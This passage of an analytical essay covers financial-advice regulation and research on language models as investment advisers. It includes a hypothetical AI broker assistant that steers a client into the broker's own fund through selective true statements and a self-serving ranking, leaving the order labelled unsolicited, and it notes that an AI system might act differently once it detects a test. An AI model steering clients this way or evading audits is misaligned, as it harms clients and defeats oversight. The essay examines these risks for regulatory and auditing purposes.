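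This influence can benefit the client. Foerster and colleagues estimated in their working paper that, for households on the margin of using an adviser, having one raised the share of the portfolio in risky assets by 30 percentage points. They relied on a 2001 rule change that made advisers scarcer everywhere in Canada except Quebec, so the estimate holds only if nothing else affected Quebec households differently from those elsewhere. They suggested that advisers may reduce clients' uncertainty or anxiety about investing. If shares earn 6 per cent a year more than safe assets, the extra risk added 1.8 percentage points a year to expected returns. But clients also paid 1.7 percentage points a year more in fees than they would have in a simple life-cycle fund, which adjusts its mix to the investor's age.

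A client who has learned from her adviser why shares can suit a long-term investor may give the same answers on a risk questionnaire as one whose adviser has talked her out of a reasonable fear. An examiner could not tell from their profiles which client was which, and the clients themselves might not know which had happened to them.

### Risk capacity as an anchor

Risk capacity seems to offer a way out, because an adviser cannot talk a client into having more money. Her income, debts and savings appear in documents that an examiner can check. Suppose that she has savings of $W$, that she must have at least $N$ of them by a certain date, and that a regulator requires her adviser to allow for a fall in shares of a fraction $d$. If the rest of her savings keep their value, the largest share she can afford to put in the stock market is

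$$w_{\max} = \frac{W - N}{dW}$$

If she has savings of 100,000 dollars, needs 80,000 for a house in two years, and shares could fall by 40 per cent, she can hold at most 50 per cent of her savings in shares. A portfolio with 62 per cent in shares would exceed that limit, whatever she had said about her tolerance for risk. If she needed 90,000 for the house, the limit would drop to 25 per cent, and even the 31 per cent portfolio would be too risky.

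The savings in this calculation can be checked against records, but the 80,000 dollars and the two years depend on the client's plans. Schwab's *How to Determine Your Risk Tolerance Level* explains that a longer time horizon generally lets a client take more risk, and suggests dividing her money into buckets with separate goals. If an adviser persuades her that the house can wait ten years, her limit rises even though her savings haven't changed. The adviser who told the British steelworker that he could retire at 55 changed his client's plans as well as his pension.

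Capacity is therefore most objective where it depends on debts, dependants and income, and least so where it depends on what the client intends to do. It also sets only an upper limit on risk. A client who can afford to hold half her savings in shares might be better off with 10 per cent or with 50. An adviser who earns most from cautious products, such as some annuities, could sell her too many of them without coming near the limit.

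### Language models as advisers

The Canadian advisers responded rather weakly to their clients' traits, whereas language models respond strongly, but mainly to one trait. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, call this heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision that should depend on many factors comes to depend on one or two. They invented 1,000 clients who varied in traits such as age, income, savings, debt, dependants, time horizon and risk tolerance. GPT-4o and three versions of the newer GPT-5.4 then built a portfolio for each client from a list of 20 products.

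Ross and Lo next trained simple statistical models to predict the portfolios from the client profiles, and measured how much each trait contributed to the prediction. For the amount in shares, stated risk tolerance carried 88 per cent of the weight in GPT-4o and 55 per cent in GPT-5.4. Income contributed very little. When Ross and Lo required GPT-4o to search the web first, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82 to 42 per cent for cash and savings, but only from 88 to 81 per cent for shares. In the small version of GPT-5.4, web search increased the weight of risk tolerance for shares. Web search also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios vary less between clients.

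One possible defence of the models is that risk aversion is the only thing that distinguishes one client from another in the formula for the risky share, so a model that followed the simplest theory perfectly would show heuristic collapse. Ross and Lo reply that suitability requires an adviser to weigh capacity as well as willingness, and they are right about any client who has heavy debts or will need her money soon. But their invented clients combined traits almost at random, and the measured weights depend partly on how widely each trait varied. The drop from 88 to 55 per cent also suggests that newer models rely less on this one answer, though still heavily.

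A reviewer who read one client's file would probably miss the problem, because a model's written reasons can mention the client's age and debts even if those facts hardly affected the portfolio. An auditor with access to the system can find the problem by submitting a thousand invented client profiles. No one can do that with a human adviser, so an AI adviser is easier to examine in this respect.

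Relying heavily on one questionnaire answer matters more because the answer is unstable. Bakshi and colleagues took 800 households from the Survey of Consumer Finances and asked seven recent language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, how much each household should hold in stocks. They asked once with the household's 2007 risk answer and once with its 2009 answer, keeping every other fact the same. The recommended stock share moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

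Bakshi and colleagues also told the models that they had to act in the client's best interest, but the swings stayed about the same. A duty of loyalty does not help much here, since even a perfectly loyal adviser would go wrong if he trusted an unreliable answer. The paper does not claim that the models advise worse than people.

Many people who ask a chatbot about money never fill in a questionnaire. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34 per cent included a dollar amount. If a human adviser relied on so little information, the client profile would probably not satisfy FINRA's rule.

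Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice of GPT-5.2 every year from the age of 22. For each year of a simulated life, they

1. drew messages from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status,
2. replaced the figures in those messages with the simulated person's own,
3. sent the messages to GPT-5.2 and had a smaller model turn its advice into dollar amounts, and
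4. applied random changes in wages, employment and investment returns before moving on to the next year.

Nearly everyone in the simulation came to own shares, whereas a third of the actual respondents held none. Shares made up about 65 per cent of simulated savings on average, and the proportion fell after about age 45. Virtually everyone in the simulation had more than 10,000 dollars in savings by age 30, while more than a fifth of actual respondents in every age group had less than that. The advice would thus move most people closer to what standard theory recommends. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. The simulation assumes that people follow the model's advice, which real clients may not.

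The same results show how much a model fills in when the client says little. Choukhmane and colleagues worked backwards from the advice to the preferences that would justify it. The advice implied a risk aversion of 5.3, which is unremarkable, and patience so high that a client would have to value future spending more than present spending. Hardly any clients would describe themselves that way. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may recommend high savings because people tend to fall short of their targets. That might be wise, but it is a judgement about clients in general that no individual client has made or seen.

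Advice also varied with who wrote the messages. In simulations with identical luck, messages from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to 5.7 per cent less wealth at age 60 than messages from people who had. Messages from women led to 4.1 per cent less than messages from men. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that did not reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The recommended share of diversified stock funds was 1.5 percentage points lower for women's messages labelled female than for men's messages labelled male. About two thirds of that gap came from differences in what women and men wrote, and one third from the label alone.

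These differences are small compared with the random variation in the advice. When the same person's messages went through the whole process five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points. No single client could detect a bias of 1.5 points amid that variation, but it would shift the advice to millions of users in the same direction.

A chatbot could ask for whatever the client has left out. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI advisers identified preferences in conversation about as well as a human expert for two thirds of the investor profiles tested, but their accuracy was close to random for the risk-taking profile. Participants sometimes misunderstood the questions, and the models sometimes overrode their answers.

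### Ways to break the circle

An independent party could question the client before she meets the adviser. Someone who sells nothing has no reason to slant the questions and needs no investment expertise to read out a fixed questionnaire. This would prevent most falsification and most leading questions. It would also give an examiner a record of what the client thought before the adviser could influence her.

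Fuller, more standardized information can improve advice by itself. When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced the respondents' messages with a structured prompt that stated every relevant fact, simulated clients cut their spending less after losing a job, and the implied patience fell to an ordinary level. The models still did not rebalance portfolios. This test changed the information and the instructions but not who collected the information, so it provides little evidence about the value of independence.

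Even if an independent party draws up the client's profile, the adviser can later persuade her that her first answers were too timid and invite her to revise them. A rule could require the independent party to handle every revision, but she would still bring the beliefs that the adviser had given her. If she had used the same AI system for years before anyone asked about her attitude to risk, even the first profile might reflect its influence.

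Repeated measurement deals with a different problem. If one question has a reliability of $\rho$, the average of $k$ equally good questions has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Bakshi and colleagues calculate that three such questions would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.73, but they did not test this. Three questions they did add made the models more cautious but did not make the advice detectably steadier relative to the differences between clients.

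Asking a client about a discrepancy between her answers worked much better than simply warning the models that such answers are unreliable. The warning led them to recommend 22 per cent in stocks, up from 4, for people who had refused to take any risk. In a scripted test of the follow-up question, a client's new answer differed from her old one by one level, and the models' advice moved by 33.5 percentage points. When the adviser asked about the discrepancy and the client explained that she had picked the wrong statement, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When she confirmed that she had changed her mind, the advice followed her new answer, though real clients are less clear than a script.

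Averaging a client's answers and asking follow-up questions remove random error but not the adviser's influence. A client whom an adviser has thoroughly persuaded will give the same answer every time, so consistency doesn't prove that the attitude is her own. An adviser could also query only the answers that would cost him money, asking cautious clients whether they are sure but not asking bold ones. An examiner could detect this by counting the queries, and could test an AI adviser for it with invented clients.

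Measuring a client's risk attitudes repeatedly is a better check on the adviser's influence if an independent party does it, once before the advice and again some months later. One client's change of mind doesn't prove influence, but if thousands of one adviser's clients drift towards the attitudes that justify its most profitable products, an examiner has grounds to investigate without having to judge any one portfolio. The drift could still be innocent, since good teaching also changes people's minds in a common direction.

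Limits based on capacity require the least trust in the adviser. A regulator can set the size of the fall that advisers must plan for, and an auditor can check the client's debts and savings against documents, however capable the adviser is. To stop an adviser from loosening the limit by rewriting the client's plans, the rule could require the client to confirm any new goal or date with someone else and wait before it takes effect. Such limits would sometimes block good advice. A superhuman adviser might correctly see that a client could safely take more risk than the formula allows, but the client would lose the extra return because nobody could verify the adviser's judgment.

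## When the duty begins: recommendations and unsolicited orders

A US broker owes a client Reg BI duties only when he makes a recommendation. If the client picks an investment herself and he carries out her order, he does not have to ask whether it suits her. Her profile and the comparison of costs matter only once someone has decided that the broker's words amounted to a recommendation.

### The American test

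The SEC chose not to define "recommendation" when it adopted Reg BI in 2019. It thought a fixed definition might cover too much, too little or both, and kept the approach FINRA already used. An examiner asks whether an investor could reasonably view a communication as a "call to action", and whether it would reasonably influence her to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a broker tailors the communication to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

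General education does not count as a recommendation. A broker may explain risk and return, show what inflation does to savings, estimate how much income a client will need in retirement, or assess her investor profile. He may hand out a brochure on borrowing to invest, but if he suggests that she borrow to invest, he has made a recommendation. Educational material also loses its exemption if, alone or combined with other communications, it points her to a particular security or strategy.

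The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, applied these ideas to websites in 2001. A broker who offers a search tool does not recommend the shares that a customer finds by setting her own criteria, but a broker who analyses her online activity and sends her specific investment suggestions is making a recommendation. In its 2011 guidance on the suitability rule, FINRA added that several actions can together amount to a recommendation even if none would count alone, and that it makes no difference whether a person or a computer program started the communication.

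A broker can make a recommendation by staying silent. If a broker has agreed to monitor a client's account and proposes no change at the agreed time, the SEC treats the silence as a recommendation to hold. It does not do so when the broker looks at the account without having agreed to.

### Orders that count as the client's own

Reg BI does not cover self-directed or otherwise unsolicited trades, even if the same customer receives recommendations about other investments. A broker also does not have to refuse an order that contradicts his advice. But according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest*, if a customer with a self-directed account discusses a trade with the firm before making it, Reg BI may apply, depending on what the firm tells her.

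The exemption for unsolicited orders makes sense because a client who has already decided on a trade needs someone to execute it cheaply, and a broker who had to judge the suitability of every order would charge for it or turn some clients away. But the exemption also gives brokers a reason to mark trades they recommended as unsolicited. Firms commonly mark each order as solicited or unsolicited, and a reviewer is less likely to question the suitability of an unsolicited one.

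In 1998 the SEC sanctioned OLDE Discount, a Detroit brokerage, for abusive sales practices that included marking solicited orders as unsolicited. FINRA still disciplines individual brokers for mislabeling orders, usually under its record-keeping rule, because a false label makes the firm's books inaccurate. An investigator can prove the label is false with a recorded call or an email. Investigators can also look for suspicious patterns, such as a dozen of a broker's clients ordering the same obscure share in one week, each supposedly on their own initiative. They don't have to judge the share itself, so the check should still work when the adviser knows far more than they do.

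### Lighter duties in the European Union

Under MiFID II, a firm must assess suitability when it gives investment advice, which means a personal recommendation. A recommendation counts as personal only if it is for a transaction in a particular investment and the firm either presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on her circumstances.

A firm that sells without advising must usually run an appropriateness test instead. The firm asks about the client's knowledge and experience, and warns her if the product seems inappropriate or if she has told it too little to judge, though she can ignore the warning. The test does not cover her goals or her ability to bear losses, so a knowledgeable client could pass it and still buy a product whose losses she cannot afford.

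Firms can skip even this test for execution-only orders. The product must be simple, such as a listed share or an ordinary retail fund, and the client must have asked for the service on her own initiative. The firm must tell her that it will not check whether the product is appropriate, and it must still manage its conflicts of interest.

Under the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, an order is not at the client's own initiative if she places it in response to a personalised communication that invites her to make a specific transaction or is intended to influence her towards it. This is closer to an influence test than the American "call to action" is, but it depends on intention, and an AI adviser can influence clients in ways that nobody at the firm intended. The consequence of failing the own-initiative condition is also mild, since the firm then owes the client only the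 appropriateness test.

### A sale in which nobody says "buy"

Suppose a 58-year-old client has $100,000 in a savings account that pays 3 per cent interest. Over several days, she asks her US broker's AI assistant about money, and everything it tells her is true.

1. She asks whether her savings are safe. The assistant replies that, at 3 per cent inflation, 100,000 dollars will buy in 20 years only what 55,400 dollars buys today. It leaves out that her interest would make up the loss, before tax.
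2. It asks when she will retire and what worries her. She is afraid of running out of money, and it explains that some retired people live on funds that pay a monthly income.
3. She asks which funds do that. It lists three, ranked by last year's payout, which puts the broker's own fund at the top. A ranking by cost would have put that fund last.
4. She asks whether the fund has ever cut its payments. The assistant replies that it has not, and leaves out that the fund opened only three years ago.
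5. She decides to invest 60,000 dollars. The assistant opens an order form and reminds her that the choice is hers. The broker records an unsolicited order.

The first two exchanges look like education, because the effects of inflation and the assessment of a client's profile are both on the SEC's list of exempt topics. Rules against fraud still apply to education, but they offer limited help here. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the misleading-statements part of the main securities-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The answer about payments could well be a half-truth, since an unbroken record means much less over three years than over thirty. Leaving out the ranking by cost might be a pure omission. Someone would also have to prove intent or recklessness, which is difficult when software chose the facts.

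The duty under Reg BI probably begins at the third exchange. The client asked for the list, which helps the broker's case, but the assistant chose the sequence of the funds after asking about her circumstances. By the fifth exchange, an examiner who read the whole conversation could reasonably treat it as a recommendation under FINRA's principle about a series of actions, even if the order was marked "unsolicited". In the EU, the firm would struggle to call this an execution-only order. Whether the firm had given advice would depend on whether the assistant had implicitly presented the fund as suitable for her.

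The rules as written therefore cover the conversation fairly well, but somebody has to read the conversation before they can be applied. The order form gives a reviewer no reason to do so, and a client who thinks the fund was her own idea is unlikely to complain. An investment adviser could not use this gap so easily, because his fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship with his client.

A transcript would show what the assistant told the client but not what it left out. To learn how the assistant chose what to include, an examiner would need the facts the system retrieved, the rule it used to rank the funds, the broker's instructions to it, and its answers to other clients. Human advisers keep most of this in their heads. A firm could store all of it for an AI adviser, and an examiner could then rerun the conversation after changing which of the three funds belonged to the broker. If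 the assistant switched to ranking by cost whenever the broker owned the cheapest fund, even an examiner who knew nothing about funds could see the bias.

None of this helps if the client has the first four exchanges with a general-purpose chatbot and then places the order through a broker who doesn't know about those exchanges. The broker has recommended nothing, so he is accurate in labeling the order unsolicited. Reg BI does not bind the chatbot's developer because the developer is not a broker.

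### Prompts in trading apps

Trading apps can influence customers without any conversation. In December 2020 the Massachusetts securities regulator filed a complaint against Robinhood, a broker whose customers trade mainly through a phone app. The state had recently made brokers fiduciaries when they advise retail customers. According to the complaint, Robinhood encouraged frequent trading with push notifications, lists of popular shares and digital confetti after some trades. One customer with no investment experience made more than 12,700 trades in just over six months. Robinhood replied that its customers directed their own trades and that it made no recommendations.

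The three features raise different problems. A notification that suggests a particular share to a selected customer is close to the NASD's 2001 example. A list of popular shares includes particular securities, but every customer can see the same list. Confetti doesn't refer to any security, so a test about particular securities can hardly apply to it, although it may well lead people to trade more.

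A trial judge struck down the Massachusetts rule in 2022. The state's highest court reinstated it in August 2023, holding that the regulator had authority to adopt it and that Reg BI did not displace it. In January 2024 Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million and change its app, in a settlement that also covered a data breach. No court decided whether the prompts were recommendations.

In July 2023 the SEC tried to avoid that question by proposing a rule for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology in their dealings with investors. A firm would have had to identify conflicts of interest in its use of the technology and eliminate, or neutralise the effect of, any that put its own interest ahead of investors'. The rule would have covered prompts, rankings and design features whether or not they amounted to recommendations, so it would have applied to the broker's assistant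 from the first exchange.

Firms objected that the SEC had defined the technology so broadly that the proposed rule might cover an ordinary spreadsheet or retirement calculator. The objection was reasonable, because a definition that includes nearly every tool makes firms search for conflicts in many places where there are none. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Even if adopted, the rule would not have covered a chatbot from a company that was neither a broker nor an adviser, or a system that steered clients badly without a conflict of interest.

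### Publishers and personalised chatbots

The Investment Advisers Act is the other US law that might apply to a chatbot. It covers people in the business of advising others about securities for pay, but it excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on this exclusion concerned a man the SEC had already removed from the profession.

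Christopher Lowe ran an investment advisory firm until the SEC revoked its registration in 1981, after he was convicted of offences that included taking a client's money. He went on publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the Investment Advisers Act's exclusion for publishers. Their advice was not tailored to any subscriber's portfolio or needs. They contained genuine commentary rather than promotion, and they were meant to appear on a regular schedule rather than whenever there was a chance to tout a share. The Court thought that Congress had wanted to regulate personal advice, in which an adviser deals with a client's particular concerns and a relationship of trust can develop. The Court also wanted to avoid a conflict with the freedom of the press.

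A chatbot that gives every user the same market summary each morning resembles Lowe's newsletters. A chatbot that asks about a user's age, debts and fears before it answers does not, because it writes each answer for one person, whenever she asks. Lowe's subscribers could compare what they had read, and a journalist or regulator could buy a copy, but only the user sees the chatbot's answer unless she or the developer shares it.

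The exclusion therefore fits a personalised chatbot badly, but losing it does not automatically make the developer an investment adviser. The SEC would still have to show that the developer was in the business of advising about securities and received compensation for it. A monthly subscription might count as compensation, but the developer could reply that its users pay for a general tool that also writes emails and computer code. The Court's free-speech concerns in *Lowe* would also arise. A developer that sold a chatbot specifically for choosing investments would have a much weaker defence.

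### The UK's choice to wait

The FCA has considered general-purpose tools more directly. It commissioned one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), dated 6 July 2026, lists seven recommendations. The first is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity.

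The review drew on an April 2026 survey by Yonder Consulting. According to the FCA, the survey covered more than 5,000 people with a day-to-day bank account, and quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and internet ability kept the sample representative. A fifth said they would be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they had set. Mills (2026) reports in *AI and the future of retail financial services* that about 26 per cent trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while only 9 per cent of consumers use traditional advice. These two figures do not show that chatbots already advise more people than professionals do, because people can trust a tool without acting on its answers.

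Mills uses a spectrum with five roles for the human:

- An operator uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise a product's terms.
- A collaborator plans and acts together with the AI.
- A consultant gives guidance while the AI compares options and recommends, and still makes the decision.
- An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
- An observer sets limits in advance and monitors what the AI does within them.

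The invented client moved along most of this spectrum in a few days, from an operator asking whether her savings were safe to an approver with a completed order form. The distinction between solicited and unsolicited orders assumes that the adviser suggests and the client orders. An observer places no orders, so the only decision she could be said to have made for herself is her choice of limits. An adviser that helped her choose them has already influenced every trade that follows, even though Mills places advice-like influence in the middle of the spectrum and the deeper risks to consent at the far end.

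According to *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, Mills recommended that the FCA spend three to six months reviewing how far consumers rely on general-purpose tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm might follow. He did not propose to regulate the tools at once. Hassans describes the UK's rules as a ladder. Education explains how things work, and guidance sets out a person's options. Since April 2026, firms have also been able to give targeted support, suggesting ready-made options to groups of consumers in similar circumstances. Advice, at the top, is a personal recommendation. A chatbot can move from education to advice in one conversation without anyone deciding that it should.

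The FCA responded that October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by Rusu (2026), its chief data, information and intelligence officer. She said the answer was "to make the existing boundary clearer", not simply to expand the FCA's remit (quoted in COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*). The FCA is asking AI providers for clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA is also building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, but it will not create the public AI service for financial guidance that Mills had suggested. The examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published at the same time concern regulated firms and impose no new requirements.

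Rusu also gave figures that make the problem look urgent. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of investors between 18 and 40 with little experience have turned to AI for help with their investments, and that only 40 per cent of consumers realise they have no recourse if they act on such a tool's advice. COVER applies the 40 per cent only to people who use AI for advice. On either reading, most of these people do not know that they lack the protection a regulated adviser's client would have. A good disclaimer could correct that mistake, but it would not reveal which facts the tool had left out or give the user a remedy.

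The FCA's leaders have not ruled out a change in the law, but they are not asking for one. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, the chief executive, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the boundary may eventually have to move, which he called a question for society and Parliament. Nine days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, had stressed that the regulator would not advocate a change in the law despite the risks.

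Some lawyers doubt that a new law is necessary. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) challenges the FCA's published view that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Since 2018, UK law has defined regulated investment advice more broadly for unauthorised businesses than for most authorised firms. An authorised firm generally gives such advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, but an unauthorised business can do so by advising a client on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. A chatbot that tells a user why a named fund would be a good purchase seems to come close to that. The developer could still argue that it does not give investment advice by way of business, which Hassans considers an open question.

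### Influence as the trigger

Legislators could make an adviser's duties begin when the adviser influences a client's decision, even without recommending anything. Advisers could then no longer avoid these duties by never saying "buy". But it would be hard to establish whether the adviser influenced the decision, since the client herself may not know.

Across many clients, a firm can measure this with an experiment. Suppose that the broker randomly gives 1,000 clients the conversation described above and another 1,000 a version that ranks the funds by cost and includes the missing facts. Let $p_1$ be the share of the first group who buy the broker's fund, and $p_0$ the share of the second. Apart from chance variation, the proportion of buyers in the first group who would not have bought after the fuller version is at least

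$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If 120 clients in the first group buy the fund and 40 in the second do, that proportion is 80 of 120, or two thirds. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. An examiner only has to count orders, so the method would work even if the adviser understood investments and clients far better than the examiner. Firms that test different versions of a screen to see which sells more already collect much of this information.

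However, somebody has to write the comparison version, and no way of presenting three funds is perfectly neutral. Good advice also changes what people buy. This matters less if influence triggers a duty than it would if influence were banned, because a firm whose influence was good would only have to show that it had met its duties. A system might also behave differently once it detected a test, and slow influence would be harder to measure. To find out whether an assistant had made its users less afraid of losses over a year, the firm would have to assign users at random at the start and compare their orders months later.

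The main argument against a broad trigger is that it would make ordinary questions about money harder to answer. Almost any useful answer about money influences somebody. If each one counted as regulated advice, a provider would have to collect a client profile before explaining what a pension is, or refuse to answer. Hassans predicts that bringing every general-purpose model within the rules would mostly lead the tools to refuse questions about money. People who could never afford an adviser would lose most, and Mills sees AI as a way to help them. A wrong or slanted answer can leave them worse off than no answer, but many questions, such as how compound interest works, carry little risk of that.

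A narrower trigger would cover most of the danger at a lower cost. Full duties could begin when a system uses a client's circumstances and its answers measurably move similar clients towards a particular product or transaction. They could begin earlier if the provider earns more from one choice than from another, since it then has a reason to steer clients. General explanations would not need suitability checks, but providers might still have to keep records so that an examiner could reconstruct a series of answers. Whether these duties should fall on a chatbot's developer or on the firm that offers it to clients is a separate question.

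This trigger would still miss influence that leads to no transaction, such as when an assistant persuades a client to leave her money where it is. It would also have to apply to whole groups of conversations. None of the 120 buyers could prove that she was one of the 80 the assistant swayed, so the broker would have to owe the duty to all of them, including the 40 or so who might have bought the fund anyway.

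## How payments change the advice that clients receive

### An informed adviser with a known bias

Payments matter to a client only if they change what her adviser tells her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a client can learn from an adviser who knows more than she does and wants her to do something other than what is best for her.

Suppose the ideal share of a client's savings to hold in the stock market is $\theta$, a number from 0 to 1. Her adviser knows $\theta$, while she knows only that every value is equally likely. She wants to hold $\theta$, but he earns more when she buys more stock, so he wants her to hold $\theta + b$, where $b$ is his bias. Each loses the square of the gap between the share she holds and the share that person wants her to hold. The adviser can say anything without penalty and the client cannot check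 it, so economists call this kind of model cheap talk.

An exact figure from this adviser would be worthless. If the client took it at face value, he would add $b$ to the truth, and if she subtracted $b$, he would add $2b$. But he can credibly name a range. When $b$ is 1/20, there are three ranges: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. She then holds the midpoint of the range he names, about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. At each boundary, he is indifferent between the two adjacent ranges. If $\theta$ is 0.13, for example, he wants her to hold 0.18, which is about halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so he gains nothing by naming the wrong range.

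To keep him honest at every boundary, each range has to be wider than the one below it by $4b$. It follows that $N$ ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

When $b$ is 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can convey at most three. When $b$ is 1/4 or more, he cannot convey even two, and the client learns nothing. The lowest range is the narrowest because an adviser who wants to sell shares is most believable when he recommends few of them.

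The client in this model is never misled on average, but the advice she receives loses detail. With a bias of 1/20, her average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she had no adviser. If she let the adviser choose for her, she would always hold 0.05 too much, and her squared error would be only 0.0025. She therefore does better to trust him than to be suspicious when the bias is small, but when the bias is 0.3, letting him choose is worse than ignoring him.

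The client has to know the adviser's bias, $b$, to decide whether to trust the advice, and Crawford and Sobel assume that she does. They also assume that she reasons perfectly about how the adviser will respond to her. Both assumptions rarely hold for real clients. They would be even less realistic with a superhuman adviser, since its bias might not appear in any payment record and it could predict where the client's reasoning would go wrong.

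### Commissions and the adviser's fear of being wrong

*How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), by Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani, compares wary clients with naive ones, who believe that the advice is unbiased. Wary clients discount recommendations that earn the adviser a commission, so a firm gains little by paying for them. The firm may still pay a commission to give the adviser a reason to find out which clients its product suits. With naive clients, the firm can charge a high price and use some of the proceeds to pay the adviser a high commission. Most of the British Steel members surveyed trusted their advisers, so they were closer to the naive clients.

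In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani study an adviser who wants his commission but also cares whether his advice is right. A simplified version shows how he weighs the two. Suppose that he thinks product A suits the client with probability $q$ and that otherwise product B does. The products pay him commissions of $t_A$ and $t_B$. A suitable recommendation is worth $w$ to him, because it protects his reputation, keeps him out of court and satisfies his conscience. He recommends A if

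$$q > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{t_A - t_B}{2w}$$

If $w$ is 1,000 dollars and A pays the adviser 400 dollars more than B, he recommends A whenever it has more than a 30 per cent chance of being the right product. Clients for whom that chance is between 30 and 50 per cent therefore get a product that probably does not suit them. If both sellers raise their commissions by the same amount, the advice does not change, but clients may pay higher prices to cover the commissions. Inderst and Ottaviani also point out that the seller with lower costs can afford the higher commission, so commissions sometimes steer clients towards the product that is cheaper to supply.

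An adviser who knew exactly which product suited each client would be harder to sway with the extra 400 dollars. For him $q$ is always 0 or 1, so the money would not change his recommendation as long as $w$ was more than 400 dollars. But $w$ depends partly on the chance that somebody will notice a bad recommendation. If nobody can judge the advice, $w$ depends only on the adviser's conscience. If $w$ falls below 400 dollars, he recommends A even when he is certain that it is wrong.

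### What advisers recommended to trained actors

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained actors, posing as clients, to nearly 300 meetings with advisers in the Boston area. Some actors described a portfolio that chased recent winners. Others described one with too much in their employer's shares, a cheap and well-diversified mix of index funds, or only cash.

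The advisers tended to encourage clients who chased winners, which leads to more trading, and to push clients towards actively managed funds with higher fees, even those who already had the cheap index portfolio. They recommended actively managed funds in almost half of the meetings and an index fund in fewer than one in ten. An adviser who wanted only to help would have discouraged chasing winners and left the index portfolio largely alone.

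The actors all followed scripts, so differences between real clients cannot explain the pattern. The pattern closely fits the advisers' financial interests, but the audit could not show what the same advisers would have recommended if they had been paid differently. An adviser who believed that skilled managers beat the market would have recommended the same funds.

### Advisers who make the same mistakes themselves

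*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), by Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero, compared the personal accounts of thousands of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. Advisers typically invested their own money much as they advised clients to invest. They traded often, chased returns, bought expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. After fees, their portfolios trailed passive benchmarks by about 3 percentage points a year, similar to their clients' portfolios.

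Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers went on holding expensive portfolios after they left the industry. This is good evidence that many of them believed their own advice, since they no longer had clients to convince by holding expensive funds themselves.

If an adviser recommends an expensive fund for the commission, a regulator can change his advice by removing the commission. But an adviser who sincerely believes the fund is the best one will keep recommending it. Telling his client about the commission would not help her either, because it would suggest the wrong reason for his advice. The duty of loyalty does not cover his mistake, since he has not been disloyal. The duty of care does, but nobody can enforce it without knowing that he is mistaken.

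Payments can harm clients even when advisers sincerely believe in their mistaken advice. The annuity sales that Egan and colleagues studied followed brokers' interests much more closely than investors', which belief alone can hardly explain. Payments can also influence what advisers believe. A firm that depends on commissions has reason to hire people who already admire its funds and to train its other advisers to admire them. Those beliefs might last for years after the commissions ended.

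An AI adviser could make the same kind of mistake even if nobody paid to influence it, for example if much of the financial writing in its training data came from companies that sell funds. If the system were widely used, the error would reach everyone who asked it the same question, not just one adviser's clients.

### A sponsorship instruction for 23 language models

A researcher can easily repeat the same meeting with a language model under different payment arrangements, which is hard to do with a human adviser. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from seven families the role of an assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. One cost between $500 and $699, and the other, from a sponsoring airline, cost between $1,200 and $1,500.

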